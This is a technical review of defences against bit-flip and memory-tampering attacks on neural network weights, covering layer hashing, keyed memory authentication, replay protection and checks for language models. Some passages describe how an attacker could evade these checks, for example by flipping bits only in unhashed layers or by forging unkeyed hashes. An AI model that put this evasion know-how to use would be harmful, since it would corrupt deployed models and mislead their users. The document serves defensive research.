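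Even a perfect checksum over the integer weights would not protect the step sizes, which are stored separately. *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on vision transformers that flips bits in the step sizes. Changing one step size rescales every weight that uses it but leaves the integers, and therefore RADAR's sums, unchanged.

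## Hashes over whole layers

Because RADAR's groups are small, a large network needs thousands of signatures. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) computes a single 8-bit hash over an entire layer, regardless of its size. To save time, it hashes only the layers that an attack is most likely to hit. The device recomputes these hashes while the network processes an input, and if one doesn't match, it alerts the user to reload the weights from a clean source.

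The assumed attacker has a full copy of the weights, can flip any bits in DRAM, and knows both the hash function and which layers it covers. The attacker doesn't know the golden hashes, which sit in on-chip memory, or the order in which the weights enter the hash.

### Pearson hashing

The hash function comes from a 1990 paper by P. K. Pearson on hashing text strings. It takes one byte at a time, which suits 8-bit weights and small processors. The user first creates a table T that lists the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. The hash of the weights x₁, x₂, …, x_N then follows from one repeated step:

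h_i = T(h_{i−1} XOR x_i)

XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The last value, h_N, is the hash of the layer.

As a toy example with 2-bit numbers, suppose T turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 0, 3 and 1 respectively, the running value starts at 0, and the layer has three weights.

| Weights | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Golden hash |
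| 3, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Caught |
| 3, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Missed |

Changing one weight always changes the hash. The clean and altered computations agree until they reach that weight. There the XOR gives two different bytes, and T maps them to different outputs because no number appears twice in the table. All later weights are the same in both computations, and neither XOR with the same byte nor a lookup in T can make two different values equal, so the final hashes also differ. Unlike RADAR's guarantee for MSBs, this holds for a flip in any bit position and for several flips in the same weight.

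A second changed weight can cancel the difference, as in the last row of the table. If the clean computation has reached h and the altered one h′, the new weight x′ must satisfy

h XOR x = h′ XOR x′

Only one of the 256 possible bytes produces a miss, so Javaheripi and Koushanfar put the chance of a miss at 1/256, or 0.4%. The estimate still holds for real attackers, who mostly flip MSBs rather than pick random bytes, if they don't know T. The difference between h and h′ is then effectively random and matches an MSB flip about once in 255 times. In a simulation with a stream of 1,000 values, random changes to between 2 and 16 of them went undetected at a rate that settled near 0.004.

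If the attack changes several weights in each of l hashed layers, it goes undetected only if all l hashes collide, which has probability (1/256)^l. The paper calls this a lower bound on detection, but it is the chance of a miss. The chance of detection is 1 − (1/256)^l, which is 99.6% for one layer and 99.998% for two. If any hashed layer contains exactly one changed weight, detection is certain. If the attack changes no hashed layer, the check always misses it.

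The secret order matters because an attacker who knew both the table and the order could compute a cancelling pair of changes in advance. The paper's example is a convolution layer, whose weights form a four-dimensional array, and the user decides which dimension to go through first. If that is the whole secret, there are only 24 possible orders, so an attacker with the table could prepare a pair for one of them and succeed one time in 24. A fully shuffled order would be much harder to guess but would slow memory access.

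### Choosing layers by sensitivity

To decide which layers to hash, the user estimates how much the network's loss would change if a weight changed sign. Testing every weight separately would take too long, so Javaheripi and Koushanfar use the gradient. Going from p to −p is a change of 2p, so the loss changes by about 2p times the gradient. They drop the constant and square the result:

S(p) = (p · ∂L/∂p)²

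One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all weights. A layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores. The number is five because progressive bit search flipped, on average, no more than about five bits in any one layer.

The formula only roughly matches the attack. It models a stored 5 turning into −5, a change of 10 steps, while an MSB flip causes a change of 128. If two weights in a layer have the same gradient and the values 5 and 100, the second scores 400 times higher, although an MSB flip moves both equally far. The score therefore undervalues the small weights that the attack on ResNet-20 mostly picks. The ranking of layers was still useful, because layers 1 and 7 of ResNet-20 had the highest scores and also received the most flips.

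### Fifty attacks on each network

Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran progressive bit search 50 times on each of six image classifiers with 8-bit weights, each time until accuracy fell below random guessing. They counted an attack as detected if at least one hash didn't match. The times are from a Jetson TX2, a small embedded computer, with the network running on its GPU.

| Network | Layers | Average flips | Hashed layers for 100% detection | Time for hashing | Time for the network |
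|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11 | 90 | 1 | 0.1 ms | 110.7 ms |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 | 1.3 ms | 240.7 ms |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.1 ms | 59.4 ms |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 0.7 ms | 198.5 ms |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 9 | 3 | 1.8 ms | 229.7 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 | 0.1 ms | 182.2 ms |

An attack that spreads 90 flips over 11 layers is easy to detect. MobileNetV2 needs the most hashes because three flips can fall in many places among its 53 layers. Hashing three layers gave a detection rate of 96.2%. There were no false alarms because unchanged weights always give the same hash.

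Detecting all 50 attacks is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 94%, at 95% confidence. The number of hashed layers is also the smallest that happened to give 100% detection in these runs, so someone protecting a new network would have to run the attack on it first or hash a few extra layers for safety.

Catching every flip, rather than every attack, required hashing more layers, 7 on ResNet-18 and 8 on ResNet-20. Each layer had its own 256-byte table and a one-byte hash, for a total of 1.8 and 2.1 kilobytes. RADAR needs 5.6 and 8.2 kilobytes.

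The paper also reports that HASHTAG runs 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR, which overstates the difference. The comparison uses overhead as a share of the network's own running time, and ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds on the Jetson's CPU, over six times as long as on RADAR's simulated processor. HASHTAG added roughly 2 milliseconds and RADAR 60, so the factor is closer to 30, though the hardware differed. Part of the remaining gap is because HASHTAG hashed only 7 of the 21 layers.

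### Attacking the layers without a hash

The threat model lets the attacker know which layers have hashes, but the 50 runs used the standard attack, which ignores that knowledge. Li and colleagues, by contrast, tried evasive attacks on RADAR. The obvious way to evade the hashes is to search only the layers without them for the best bits to flip. On ResNet-18 with two hashes, this would leave 19 of 21 layers open to attack, and the check could not detect any flip in them.

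It is unclear how much harder the attack becomes. On Llama 3.1 8B, excluding the most sensitive component did not stop the search for single fatal flips. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes a similar test on Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The attack ran for three rounds, and after each round the defender protected the weights the attack had found. The attack found new targets every time but needed more flips.

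Tests on models that control robots gave more mixed results. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) removed protected weights from the list of candidates and rebuilt the attack from scratch. For models that output the robot's movements directly, protecting the 3.1% to 5.3% of weights identified as most sensitive raised the number of flips the attack needed. At three flips, the robot succeeded in 24 of 30 trials with this protection and in none of 30 in the comparison. For π₀, a model that produces movements by refining them in several steps, protecting 14% of the component responsible for movement didn't stop the attack, which moved to other weights. However, attacking π₀ took about 30 times as many flips even without protection.

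Selective hashing therefore makes an informed attacker work harder, by an amount that depends on the model, and HASHTAG's 100% detection rate applies only to an attacker who doesn't adapt. Choosing the layers at random for each input would improve the defense and add little computation. With 5 of MobileNetV2's 53 layers hashed each time, a flip that stays in DRAM would have about a 95% chance of being found within 30 inputs. No layer would be permanently safe to attack, though the network would already have given some wrong answers by the time the flip was found.

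### ModelShield hashes every layer

*ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) hashes every layer, so none is left unprotected. It is a software extension for PyTorch, a common framework for running neural networks, and it computes the hashes on the GPU. A programmer can add the check with one line of Python.

The design is unusual in keeping the golden hashes in ordinary memory next to the weights, with no secret key. A keyed hash would need a key that the attacker can't reach, and Guo, Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid changing the hardware to store one. The design is also unusual in running the check after the network has computed its answer, just before the system sends that answer to the user.

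Guo, Liu and colleagues argue that a Rowhammer attacker can't exploit either choice, because each weak cell flips in only one direction. By their argument, the attacker can't alter the stored hash to match the altered weights, or flip a weight, wait for the wrong answer, and flip the weight back before the check. Weights that pass a check after the run must therefore have been correct during it, as far as this attacker is concerned. A check before the run would not give that assurance.

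The argument about forging the hash also depends on the direction in which bits flip. Any change to the input of a good hash function changes about half of its output bits, in no predictable pattern. A 256-bit hash fits within one row of memory, and according to the studies that Guo, Liu and colleagues cite, all cells in a row flip in the same direction. If that direction is 1 to 0, the roughly 128 bits of the stored hash that are already 0 can't change, so the forgery works only if the hash of the altered weights also has a 0 in each of those places. Guo, Liu and colleagues put the chance of this at 1 in 2¹²⁷ for SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash.

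### The best number of chunks

Hashing all the weights on every run can take longer than running the network. On an NVIDIA 1080 Ti, SHA-256 took 164.20 milliseconds to hash the weights of VGG-11, while the network took 21.03 milliseconds to classify an image. Guo, Liu and colleagues made two changes to reduce the hashing time.

They replaced SHA-256 with xxHash, a much simpler function with a 64-bit output. Its output also looks random, but the function isn't designed to stop people from finding two inputs with the same hash. They consider that acceptable because a Rowhammer attacker can't write arbitrary data.

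They also split the work. Hash functions process data in blocks, and each step needs the result of the one before, so a GPU with thousands of threads can use only one of them per hash. If a layer has n blocks and each step takes time t, hashing it takes (n − 1)t. Guo, Liu and colleagues cut the layer into c chunks, hash them all at once on separate threads, and then hash the c results together. The chunks have n/c blocks each, so the total time is

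(n/c − 1)t + (c − 1)t = (n/c + c − 2)t

Using more chunks shortens the time to hash each one but lengthens the final step. The derivative of the total time with respect to c is (1 − n/c²)t, which is zero when c = √n. This gives the minimum total time, 2(√n − 1)t.

The largest layer of VGG-11 has 2,359,296 one-byte weights. SHA-256 uses 64-byte blocks, so the layer makes 36,864 blocks, and the best split is 192 chunks of 192 blocks. This split reduces the number of sequential steps from 36,863 to 382, a factor of 96. In the measurements with xxHash, the tree made the VGG-11 check 60 times faster.

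| Network | Network alone | SHA-256 | xxHash | xxHash with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.10 ms | +168% | +5.4% | +0.12% |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.51 ms | +380% | +64% | +0.97% |
| VGG-11 | 21.03 ms | +781% | +105% | +1.76% |

The paper lists 0.10% for MobileNetV2 in the last column, but its times of 0.19 and 19.51 milliseconds give 0.97%. It has no results for SHA-256 with a tree. If the tree sped up SHA-256 by the same factor of 60, the overhead on VGG-11 would be about 13%, so most of the drop from 781% probably comes from doing the work in parallel rather than from giving up cryptographic strength.

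The square root is the best choice only for a two-level tree in which each chunk's hash takes up a full block in the second step. A third level would cut the 382 steps to about 97, though there was little left to gain on networks this small.

### Attackers outside the one-way argument

ModelShield's security tests used the standard attack and assumed that the system reloads the correct weights whenever it detects a flip. Accuracy therefore stayed at its clean level for up to 300 flips. No test included an attempt to forge a hash, so only the argument about direction supports the claim that the defence resists forgery.

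That argument is much weaker for xxHash than for SHA-256. One-way flips can't change about 32 of the hash's 64 bits, so a random alteration of the weights has about a one in four billion (1 in 2³²) chance of giving a hash that such flips could produce. xxHash has no key, so an attacker with a copy of the weights can try billions of alterations on another computer, for example by adding flips that do little to the output. The scarcity of weak cells still protects the hash, because the attacker would have to flip around 16 particular bits within a single 64-bit value, and even on the RTX A5000 only about one bit in 23,000 is weak.

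The attacker could also leave the stored hash alone and look for flips that don't change the layer's hash. If a layer has 3,500 weak bits within reach, there are more sets of seven flips than there are 64-bit hashes, so some sets very likely produce the stored hash. Finding one by brute force would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is too many for most attackers, but xxHash doesn't guarantee that there is no faster method. SHA-256 makes the search infeasible, and it now looks like the better choice because GPU bit flips have become much denser since 2021.

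The one-way limit doesn't apply to someone with administrator rights on the host, or to a Rowhammer attacker who has taken over the GPU's page tables. Both can change stored values in either direction, so they can restore the weights before the check or recompute the unkeyed hash to match the altered weights.

An attacker who alters weights on the memory bus or in the GPU's own buffers leaves the copy in DRAM unchanged. A later check that reads that copy will pass without the attacker having to restore anything.

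### Hashing in hardware

Pearson hashing is a single chain over the whole layer, so it has the same problem with large layers that led to the tree in ModelShield. *AccHashtag* (Javaheripi, Chang and Koushanfar, 2022) keeps HASHTAG's method of choosing sensitive layers but addresses this problem with a hashing core on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. The core computes the hashes while the network runs, so the check doesn't have to interrupt inference. This removes much of the reason for skipping layers, but an attacker can still target any that remain unhashed.

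*SaE-FPGA* (Zhang, Wang and Bao, 2026) places a SHA-256 circuit between the accelerator's on-chip buffer and its multipliers. The weights pass through the circuit in tiles of 16 numbers, and it compares each tile's hash with a reference in on-chip flash memory. The multipliers receive only tiles whose hashes match. The check therefore happens after the weights have passed through the DRAM, the bus and the buffer, and an attacker can't reach the references by hammering DRAM.

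Storing a full hash for every tile this small would take half as much space as the weights themselves, though, because sixteen 32-bit weights take up 64 bytes and a SHA-256 hash takes up 32. For ResNet-50, one of the networks in their tests, with about 25 million weights, the hashes would take up about 50 megabytes. A whole-layer hash needs almost no storage, but the device can't finish checking it until the last weight has arrived, and the multipliers may have used the first weights by then.

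### Large language models

*SilentStriker* (2025) presents an attack that makes a language model's answers wrong but keeps them fluent. The paper dismisses hash comparison on the grounds that scanning billions of weights is "prohibitively expensive". If so, defenders would have to rely on monitoring the output, and fluent wrong answers are hard to tell from a model's ordinary mistakes.

Measurements on GPUs suggest that the overhead is manageable. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes models as they arrive in GPU memory and compares the result with a value that the publisher has signed. The aim is to catch tampering in storage or on the way to the user, and the paper mentions an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. Each GPU thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and the GPU then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until one value remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree,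 extends ModelShield's two-level tree to many levels.

The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and used 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Hashing it on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Hashing on an RTX A6000 GPU was up to 269 times faster. The largest speedup was for the cryptographic hash SHA-3, and it implies a time of about a tenth of a second or less. The fastest version reads each layer in place and needs 54 megabytes of extra memory. An alternative that first copies all the layers into a single block needs another 8.6 gigabytes, so it would not work for any model that fills more than half of the GPU's memory.

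Gan and Ghodsi assume that the attacker acts before the model reaches GPU memory, so a single check at loading cannot detect later bit flips. But the same code could run again at intervals. At the speed they measured, hashing a model with 14 billion 8-bit weights would take about 0.16 seconds. The A6000 can read at most 768 gigabytes per second, so generating one word fragment with that model takes at least 18 milliseconds, and an answer of 500 fragments takes at least 9 seconds. One full check per answer would add less than 2% to the generation time. *SilentStriker*'s objection applies to checking the weights for every fragment. RADAR also checked them that way in Liu and Chen's tests, where it more than doubled the generation time.

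Checking once per answer fits ModelShield's rule of verifying before release, but chat services usually show text as the model produces it. They would have to withhold each answer until it passed the check, or accept that users would sometimes read a corrupted answer before the check detected it.

Other recent work applies hashes to data that a weight check doesn't cover. While generating text, a language model keeps intermediate results for earlier word fragments in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Servers often share these results between users whose prompts start with the same text. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in this shared data. At 13 of the 16 bit positions in a number, the output often changed but almost always stayed coherent.

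The cache doesn't exist before deployment, so it can't have a golden hash from that time. Yamamoto and Matsuura compute a SHA-256 hash when a block of the cache is complete and check it each time another request reuses the block. The check caught all 120 flips in their test without a false alarm. Speed was 13.80 fragments per second with the check and 13.69 without, a difference they attribute to noise.

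They measured this with one request at a time, on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. On a separate graphics card, every check would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes per block to the CPU, so the overhead could be much higher. The check also misses bits that flip after it runs but before the GPU reads the weights. They modified the serving software vLLM, whose maintainers declined the patch because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

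*SILK* (2026) describes embedded checks that cover weights, KV cache and activations (the values that pass from layer to layer) together. It lists HASHTAG among the schemes that protect only weights.

During training there is no golden hash for the weights, because they change at every step. But large training runs keep several replicas of the model that should stay identical to the last bit, so their hashes can be compared with each other. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regularly hashing the weights of each replica and checking that the hashes agree. These checks helped the Laguna language model team find bugs in their training software that would otherwise have shown up only as slow drift. In one run the team also traced silently corrupted arithmetic to a single machine, after the gradients had grown to around a million.

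During training, a hash over the weights can reveal a computing error, because the weights are updated with the results of the computation. It can't reveal an error that reaches every replica equally, such as a wrong gradient that the system averages into a shared update. When a finished model answers questions, its weights don't change, so a faulty multiplier has no effect on the hashes.

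## Keyed authentication of everything read from memory

Software that hashes the weights reads them from DRAM for the check, and the multipliers fetch them again afterwards. An attacker on the memory bus can return the original weights for the check and altered ones for the multiplication. A hardware engine at the edge of the accelerator prevents this because it sits on the only path into the chip and checks each block of data as it arrives. The check uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the engine computes from the data and a secret key that never leaves the chip.

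In *GuardNN*, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) trust only the accelerator. They assume an attacker controls the host computer's software and can reach the DRAM and the bus, but can't observe or change anything inside the chip. Other designs also trust protected software on the host's CPU.

### A tag for every block

In a later design by the same team, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022), in *MGX*, compute the tag as

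tag = H_K(data, address, version)

where H_K is a hash function that depends on the key K, and the version number counts how often the chip has written to that address.

When a user loads a model into GuardNN, the weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator decrypts and hashes them, and later signs the hash so that the user can compare it with the golden signature. After hashing, it re-encrypts the weights with its own memory key, splits them into blocks, computes a tag for each block, and writes the blocks and tags to DRAM.

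Whenever the accelerator needs a block, the engine fetches the block and its tag. It then recomputes the tag from the received bytes, the requested address and the expected version number. If the tags match, the block goes to the on-chip buffer. Otherwise, the chip stops the computation. *Seculator* (2022), a similar design, reboots the whole system after a mismatch.

An attacker who can write to DRAM can recompute ModelShield's unkeyed hashes, but cannot compute a MAC without the key K. A guess at a 64-bit tag has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right, and every wrong guess raises an alarm. The tags can therefore be stored in DRAM next to the weights, and only the key needs protected storage.

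Every block in DRAM has a valid tag, so if the formula left out the address, an attacker could copy a block and its tag over a block in another layer undetected. Including the address also defeats an attacker on the bus who changes the address in a read request, since the block that comes back has a tag for the wrong address.

### Why encryption alone is not enough

Many systems encrypt memory without authenticating it. This hides the weights but doesn't stop anyone from damaging them. In counter mode, a common method, the engine uses the key, the address and the version number to generate a pad of random-looking bits, and XORs the pad with the data. It can prepare the pad before the data arrives, so decryption adds little delay. But each bit of the encrypted data then controls exactly one bit of the weight:

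| Step | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 00000101 | 5 |
| Pad | 01101100 | |
| Encrypted weight in DRAM | 01101001 | |
| After a flip of the top bit | 11101001 | |
| After decryption with the same pad | 10000101 | −123 |

The attacker gets the same −123 as without encryption and does not need to know the pad. In *Work in Progress*, Santriaji, Algary and colleagues tested such flips on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with 34,720 weights in 32-bit floating point. Flipping the top exponent bit in one weight cut accuracy from 98% to 16.5%.

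Another common mode, AES-XTS, mixes the bits within each 16-byte piece, so one flipped bit in DRAM turns sixteen 8-bit weights into random numbers. The attacker can no longer choose the new values, but without a tag the chip doesn't detect the change, and the network computes with the wrong weights.

### Replay and hash trees

A valid tag shows that the chip once wrote this data to this address, but not that the data is the latest. In a replay attack, an attacker records a block of intermediate results and its tag, then puts both back after the accelerator has overwritten the block. Without a version number, the old tag would still match.

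With the version number in the formula, the old tag fails because the engine now uses a higher number. But a general-purpose processor can write to any address at any time, so it needs a separate version number for each block, which is too many to keep on the chip. Intel's SGX, a security feature for CPUs, uses a 56-bit number for each 64-byte block, which increases storage by 11%. If those numbers are stored in DRAM, the attacker can replay them too.

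The standard solution is a hash tree. The engine computes a tag over each group of, for example, eight version numbers, then a tag over each group of eight tags, and repeats this until one tag, the root, remains. The root stays on the chip. An old version number changes the tags above it, so the result no longer matches the root. For 16 gigabytes of memory in 64-byte blocks, a tree with eight branches per node needs about ten levels.

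To check one block, the engine may have to fetch values from several of those levels. A small cache of recently verified values helps ordinary programs, which tend to reuse the same data. It helps neural networks much less because they stream through their weights and reuse a block only after the cache has dropped its values. In simulations by Hua and colleagues, this conventional protection increased memory traffic during inference by about 36% on average.

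CPU makers have also found that the tree adds a lot of overhead. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *TNPU* that the original SGX protected only 128 megabytes of memory this way. Its successor for servers encrypts all memory, but Intel dropped the hardware protection against tampering and replay.

### One counter for all the weights

Weights don't need a tree, because the chip doesn't write to them during inference. In *MGX*, a single version number covers all of them, and it fits in a register on the chip. Loading new weights raises the number by one, so blocks from the previous model no longer pass the check. In *GuardNN*, each new session also starts with a fresh memory key, which makes all earlier tags invalid.

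Activations do change, but the accelerator writes them on a schedule that the compiler fixed in advance. If it computes a matrix product in two passes, it can write the partial sums with version n + 1 and the final sums with version n + 2. The program's current pass then determines which version number the data should have when the accelerator reads it back. A network with 127 layers needs about one kilobyte of on-chip storage for these numbers. The scheme should also suit a language model's KV cache, since the model writes each entry once and then only reads it.

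The designs differ in which trusted component does the counting. MGX uses a small processor on the accelerator. TNPU, designed for phone-like chips whose CPU and accelerator share DRAM, uses protected software on the CPU. That software stores the counts in a small region of memory still protected by an integrity tree. In the tests, they took up at most 7.5 kilobytes.

GuardNN lets the untrusted host supply the version numbers for reading activations. A dishonest host could supply an old number, and the tag on the old data would then match. To expose this, the accelerator hashes the sequence of instructions it has executed, with their arguments, and signs the hash together with the output. The user can then check whether the host ran the right program, but only after it has run.

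### Measured and simulated overhead

The "conventional" column gives the slowdown from ordinary CPU-style protection with a tree on the same hardware.

| Design | Hardware | Protection | Added time | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN | FPGA prototype | Encryption only | 0.2% to 3.1% | Not tested |
| GuardNN | Simulated, like Google's first TPU | Encryption and tags | About 5% | 25% |
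| MGX | Simulated cloud and edge chips | Encryption and tags | 3.2% | 24% to 32%, including training |
| TNPU | Simulated small phone accelerator | Encryption and tags | 9.0% | 21.1% |
| TNPU | Simulated larger accelerator | Encryption and tags | 8.6% | 17.3% |

*GuardNN* gives its simulated overhead as 1.05% in the text, but this appears to be a mistake for 1.05 times the original running time, the figure in its comparison with other methods. The 3% in the abstract comes from the FPGA prototype, which does not authenticate memory and would decrypt a tampered weight and use it without raising an alarm. All the figures for authentication therefore come from simulations.

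TNPU is slower mainly because it has more tags to fetch. It keeps an 8-byte tag for each 64-byte block, the usual size on a CPU, which adds 12.5% to the traffic before caching. MGX uses one tag for 512 bytes, the amount that one real accelerator fetches at a time, which adds 1.6%. When Hua and colleagues tested their two changes separately, on-chip version numbers brought the overhead for inference down to 8%, and larger blocks brought it down to 16%.

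The simulated networks were small by current standards. TNPU's largest used 76 megabytes of memory, less than a hundredth of what a 14-billion-weight language model needs at 8 bits per weight. The extra traffic should carry over to large models reasonably well, since the ratio of tags to data doesn't depend on model size. The slowdown may not, because it depends on how much time the chip spends waiting for memory, which is most of the time when a language model is generating text.

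### When blocks and tiles don't match

Larger blocks need fewer tags, but the engine can't verify part of a block, so it has to fetch the whole block even if the accelerator needs only a few bytes.

Accelerators work on tiles, rectangular pieces of a matrix that fit in the on-chip buffer. If a matrix has 4,096 one-byte weights in each row and is stored row by row, each row of a 64-by-64 tile is 64 bytes long and lies in a different 512-byte block. To verify the tile's 4,096 bytes, the engine must read 64 whole blocks, or 32,768 bytes, eight times as much as the accelerator needs. If the weights are stored in DRAM tile by tile instead, the same tile fills exactly eight blocks, and the engine reads no extra weights.

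Rearranging the weights like this is easy because they don't change and how the chip will read them is known at compile time. Activations are harder, since one layer writes them and the next may read them in tiles of another shape. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one layer writes its output as three strips and the next reads it as a two-by-two grid. If each strip is one block, fetching one tile of the grid, a quarter of the data, means reading two strips, or two thirds of the data.

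SecureLoop is a design tool that searches for the tiles and blocks that fit together best across layers. It tries every possible block layout and calculates the extra traffic for each. On the same accelerator, the best choice improved performance by up to 33%. The typical gain is smaller, but the maximum is several times the entire overhead reported for MGX, so a poor layout could easily cancel the benefit of large blocks.

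Some data doesn't suit large blocks. Recommendation models look up short, scattered rows in very large tables, so Hua and colleagues kept 64-byte blocks for those tables.

### Encrypting weights together with their parity

A parity bit hidden in each weight needs no extra memory, but it cannot detect two flips in the same weight. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 chip that reduces this risk by encrypting the weights together with their parity bits. It also has a sensor for faults inside the chip.

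How much this helps depends on the encryption. The AES cipher works on 16 bytes at a time, enough for sixteen 8-bit weights. If the engine applies it to the data directly, any change to those bytes in DRAM makes all sixteen weights effectively random after decryption. Each weight then has an even chance of passing its parity check, so the group passes about once in 65,536 tries. With 32-bit weights, only four fit in 16 bytes, and the group passes about once in 16. In counter mode, encryption doesn't help detect two flips in the same weight, because the same two bits flip in the decrypted weight and its parity stays the same.

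An attacker who gets through can't choose the new weights, which rules out most targeted attacks, but a one in 65,536 chance of getting through is a far weaker guarantee than one in 2⁶⁴. The parity bit also reduces precision. Losing one bit hardly matters in a 32-bit weight, but it is an eighth of an 8-bit weight and a quarter of a 4-bit one. The scheme therefore looks most useful for small devices that can't spare the memory traffic for tags.

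### Storage and bandwidth for 70 billion weights

A language model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. Storing an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of weights takes another 70 ÷ 64 × 8 = 8.75 gigabytes. The last row of the table assumes 80 layers with seven weight matrices each, as in Llama 3 70B.

| Check | Storage | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8-byte tag per 64 bytes | 8.75 GB | 12.5% |
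| 8-byte tag per 512 bytes | 1.09 GB | 1.6% |
| RADAR, 2 bits per 512 weights | 34 MB | 0.05% |
| One SHA-256 hash per weight matrix | 18 KB | Under 0.0001% |

Liu and Chen tested RADAR on the H200, a data-centre GPU with a 50-megabyte second-level cache. RADAR's signatures would fill about two thirds of that cache, and they must stay on the chip because RADAR's security depends on the attacker not reaching them. The MAC tags for the larger blocks would take up more than 20 times the cache's capacity, but they can stay in DRAM. A MAC therefore needs far more total storage than RADAR but almost no on-chip storage, which is scarce.

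Reading the tags also takes time. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes at least 14.6 milliseconds and produces one word fragment for each user. The tags add 1.8 milliseconds with 64-byte blocks and 0.2 with 512-byte blocks. Unlike RADAR in software, an engine in the load path doesn't read the weights a second time.

Storing the tags in space that the memory already sets aside for error correction can avoid the extra reads. Server memory modules with error correction have a separate chip for the check bits, which the processor reads in parallel with the data. *HashTag*, by Lamster, Unterguggenberger and colleagues (unrelated to HASHTAG), replaces the usual code in that chip with a short hash and some parity bits, which detects complicated errors better and leaves a few bits free. On DDR4 modules, each 64 bytes of data come with 8 bytes of check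 bits, the same size as TNPU's tag. A full-size tag would therefore leave no room for correcting errors, and every stray bit flip would stop the machine.

The cryptography may be the harder limit. Hua and colleagues estimate in *GuardNN* that Google's first TPU, with a memory bandwidth of 34 gigabytes per second, would need 344 small AES engines to keep up. Built in the TPU's 28-nanometre process, the engines would add 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power. The H200 has about 140 times the memory bandwidth, and enough of these engines to match it would cover about 150 square millimetres and draw nearly 190 watts. A modern process would shrink both figures considerably, and larger engines may be more efficient, but Lee and colleagues also name rising memory bandwidth as a main obstacle for this kind of protection.

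### Trust in HBM and attacks on the bus

Authentication adds the most overhead in high-bandwidth memory, where designers also have the best excuse to omit it. Some research designs for secure GPUs trust this memory because its bus runs inside the package. Others, as Lee and colleagues note, authenticate GPU memory as a CPU would, partly because many consumer cards have their DRAM in separate packages on the board.

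The confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA's H100, the H200's predecessor, treats the HBM as trusted. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU but leaves the contents of the HBM unencrypted. This is reasonable for secrecy, since reading wires inside a package takes expensive equipment, but weaker for integrity, because Rowhammer, which researchers have demonstrated on HBM2, changes data inside the memory itself. Only error correction and the separation of customers protect the weights against it.

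Tampering with the memory bus outside the chip package has become cheap. In 2025 a team led from KU Leuven presented Battering RAM, a circuit board that costs about $50 and sits between a server's CPU and its DDR4 memory. On command, the board redirects memory addresses so that the CPU receives encrypted data from the wrong place or from an earlier time. The attack worked against Intel's server version of SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both encrypt memory without a MAC and version number on each block. The engine in MGX would reject the redirected data because the address or the version would not match.

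The attacker needs access to the server, for example as a dishonest data centre employee or somewhere along the supply chain. For a GPU with HBM, the weights are exposed on the host, because they usually pass through the CPU's memory on their way to the GPU. If someone alters them there, an engine on the GPU will compute valid tags for the wrong weights. The golden signature therefore has to be compared with a hash that the accelerator computes after the weights arrive, as GuardNN does in hardware and Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry does in software.

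## What a passed check proves

An engine at the chip's edge checks every block of weights that arrives, but the weights still have some way to go before the chip uses them. Call the clean weights w, the bytes that the system reads for the check c, and the bytes that reach the multipliers u. The check compares a hash, checksum or MAC of c with the value expected for w. The user wants to know whether the network's output is the one that w would have produced. A match shows this only if:

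- c = w, so the match isn't a collision
- u = c, so the multipliers get the same bytes that the system checked
- the chip runs the right program on u and calculates correctly
- w really is the model that its owner meant to deploy

A stronger hash makes collisions rarer but has no effect on the other conditions.

### How much a match should reassure the user

Let p be the chance, before any check, that someone has altered a layer, and m the chance that an altered layer still produces a match. An unaltered layer always matches, so by Bayes' rule

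P(altered, given a match) = p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

HASHTAG's 8-bit hash misses changes to several weights in a layer about 1 time in 256. If attackers have altered 1 in 1,000 layers in DRAM, a matching hash lowers the chance that a given layer is altered from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 256,000.

Now suppose an attacker alters the layer in the on-chip buffer, after the check. The hash matches with or without this change, so m is 1 and the formula gives p. The chance of tampering is still 1 in 1,000, and would be the same with SHA-256. A match is no evidence about tampering after the checking point.

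### A stored 5 that becomes −123

The table follows one weight whose most significant bit flips on its way into the buffer. The input to the multiplier is 10.

| Stage | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads DRAM for the hash | 00000101 | 5 |
| The chip fetches the weight from DRAM | 00000101 | 5 |
| The weight reaches the buffer after a fault in the load path | 10000101 | −123 |
| The multiplier computes the product | | −1,230 instead of 50 |
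| Software reads DRAM again for a second hash | 00000101 | 5 |

The product is off by 1,280. If the layer adds up 512 products with magnitudes around 50 and random signs, the correct total is typically about 50 × √512, or 1,130, so this one error can be larger than the total itself. In a convolution layer, the same weight multiplies an input at every position in the image, so the error repeats many times.

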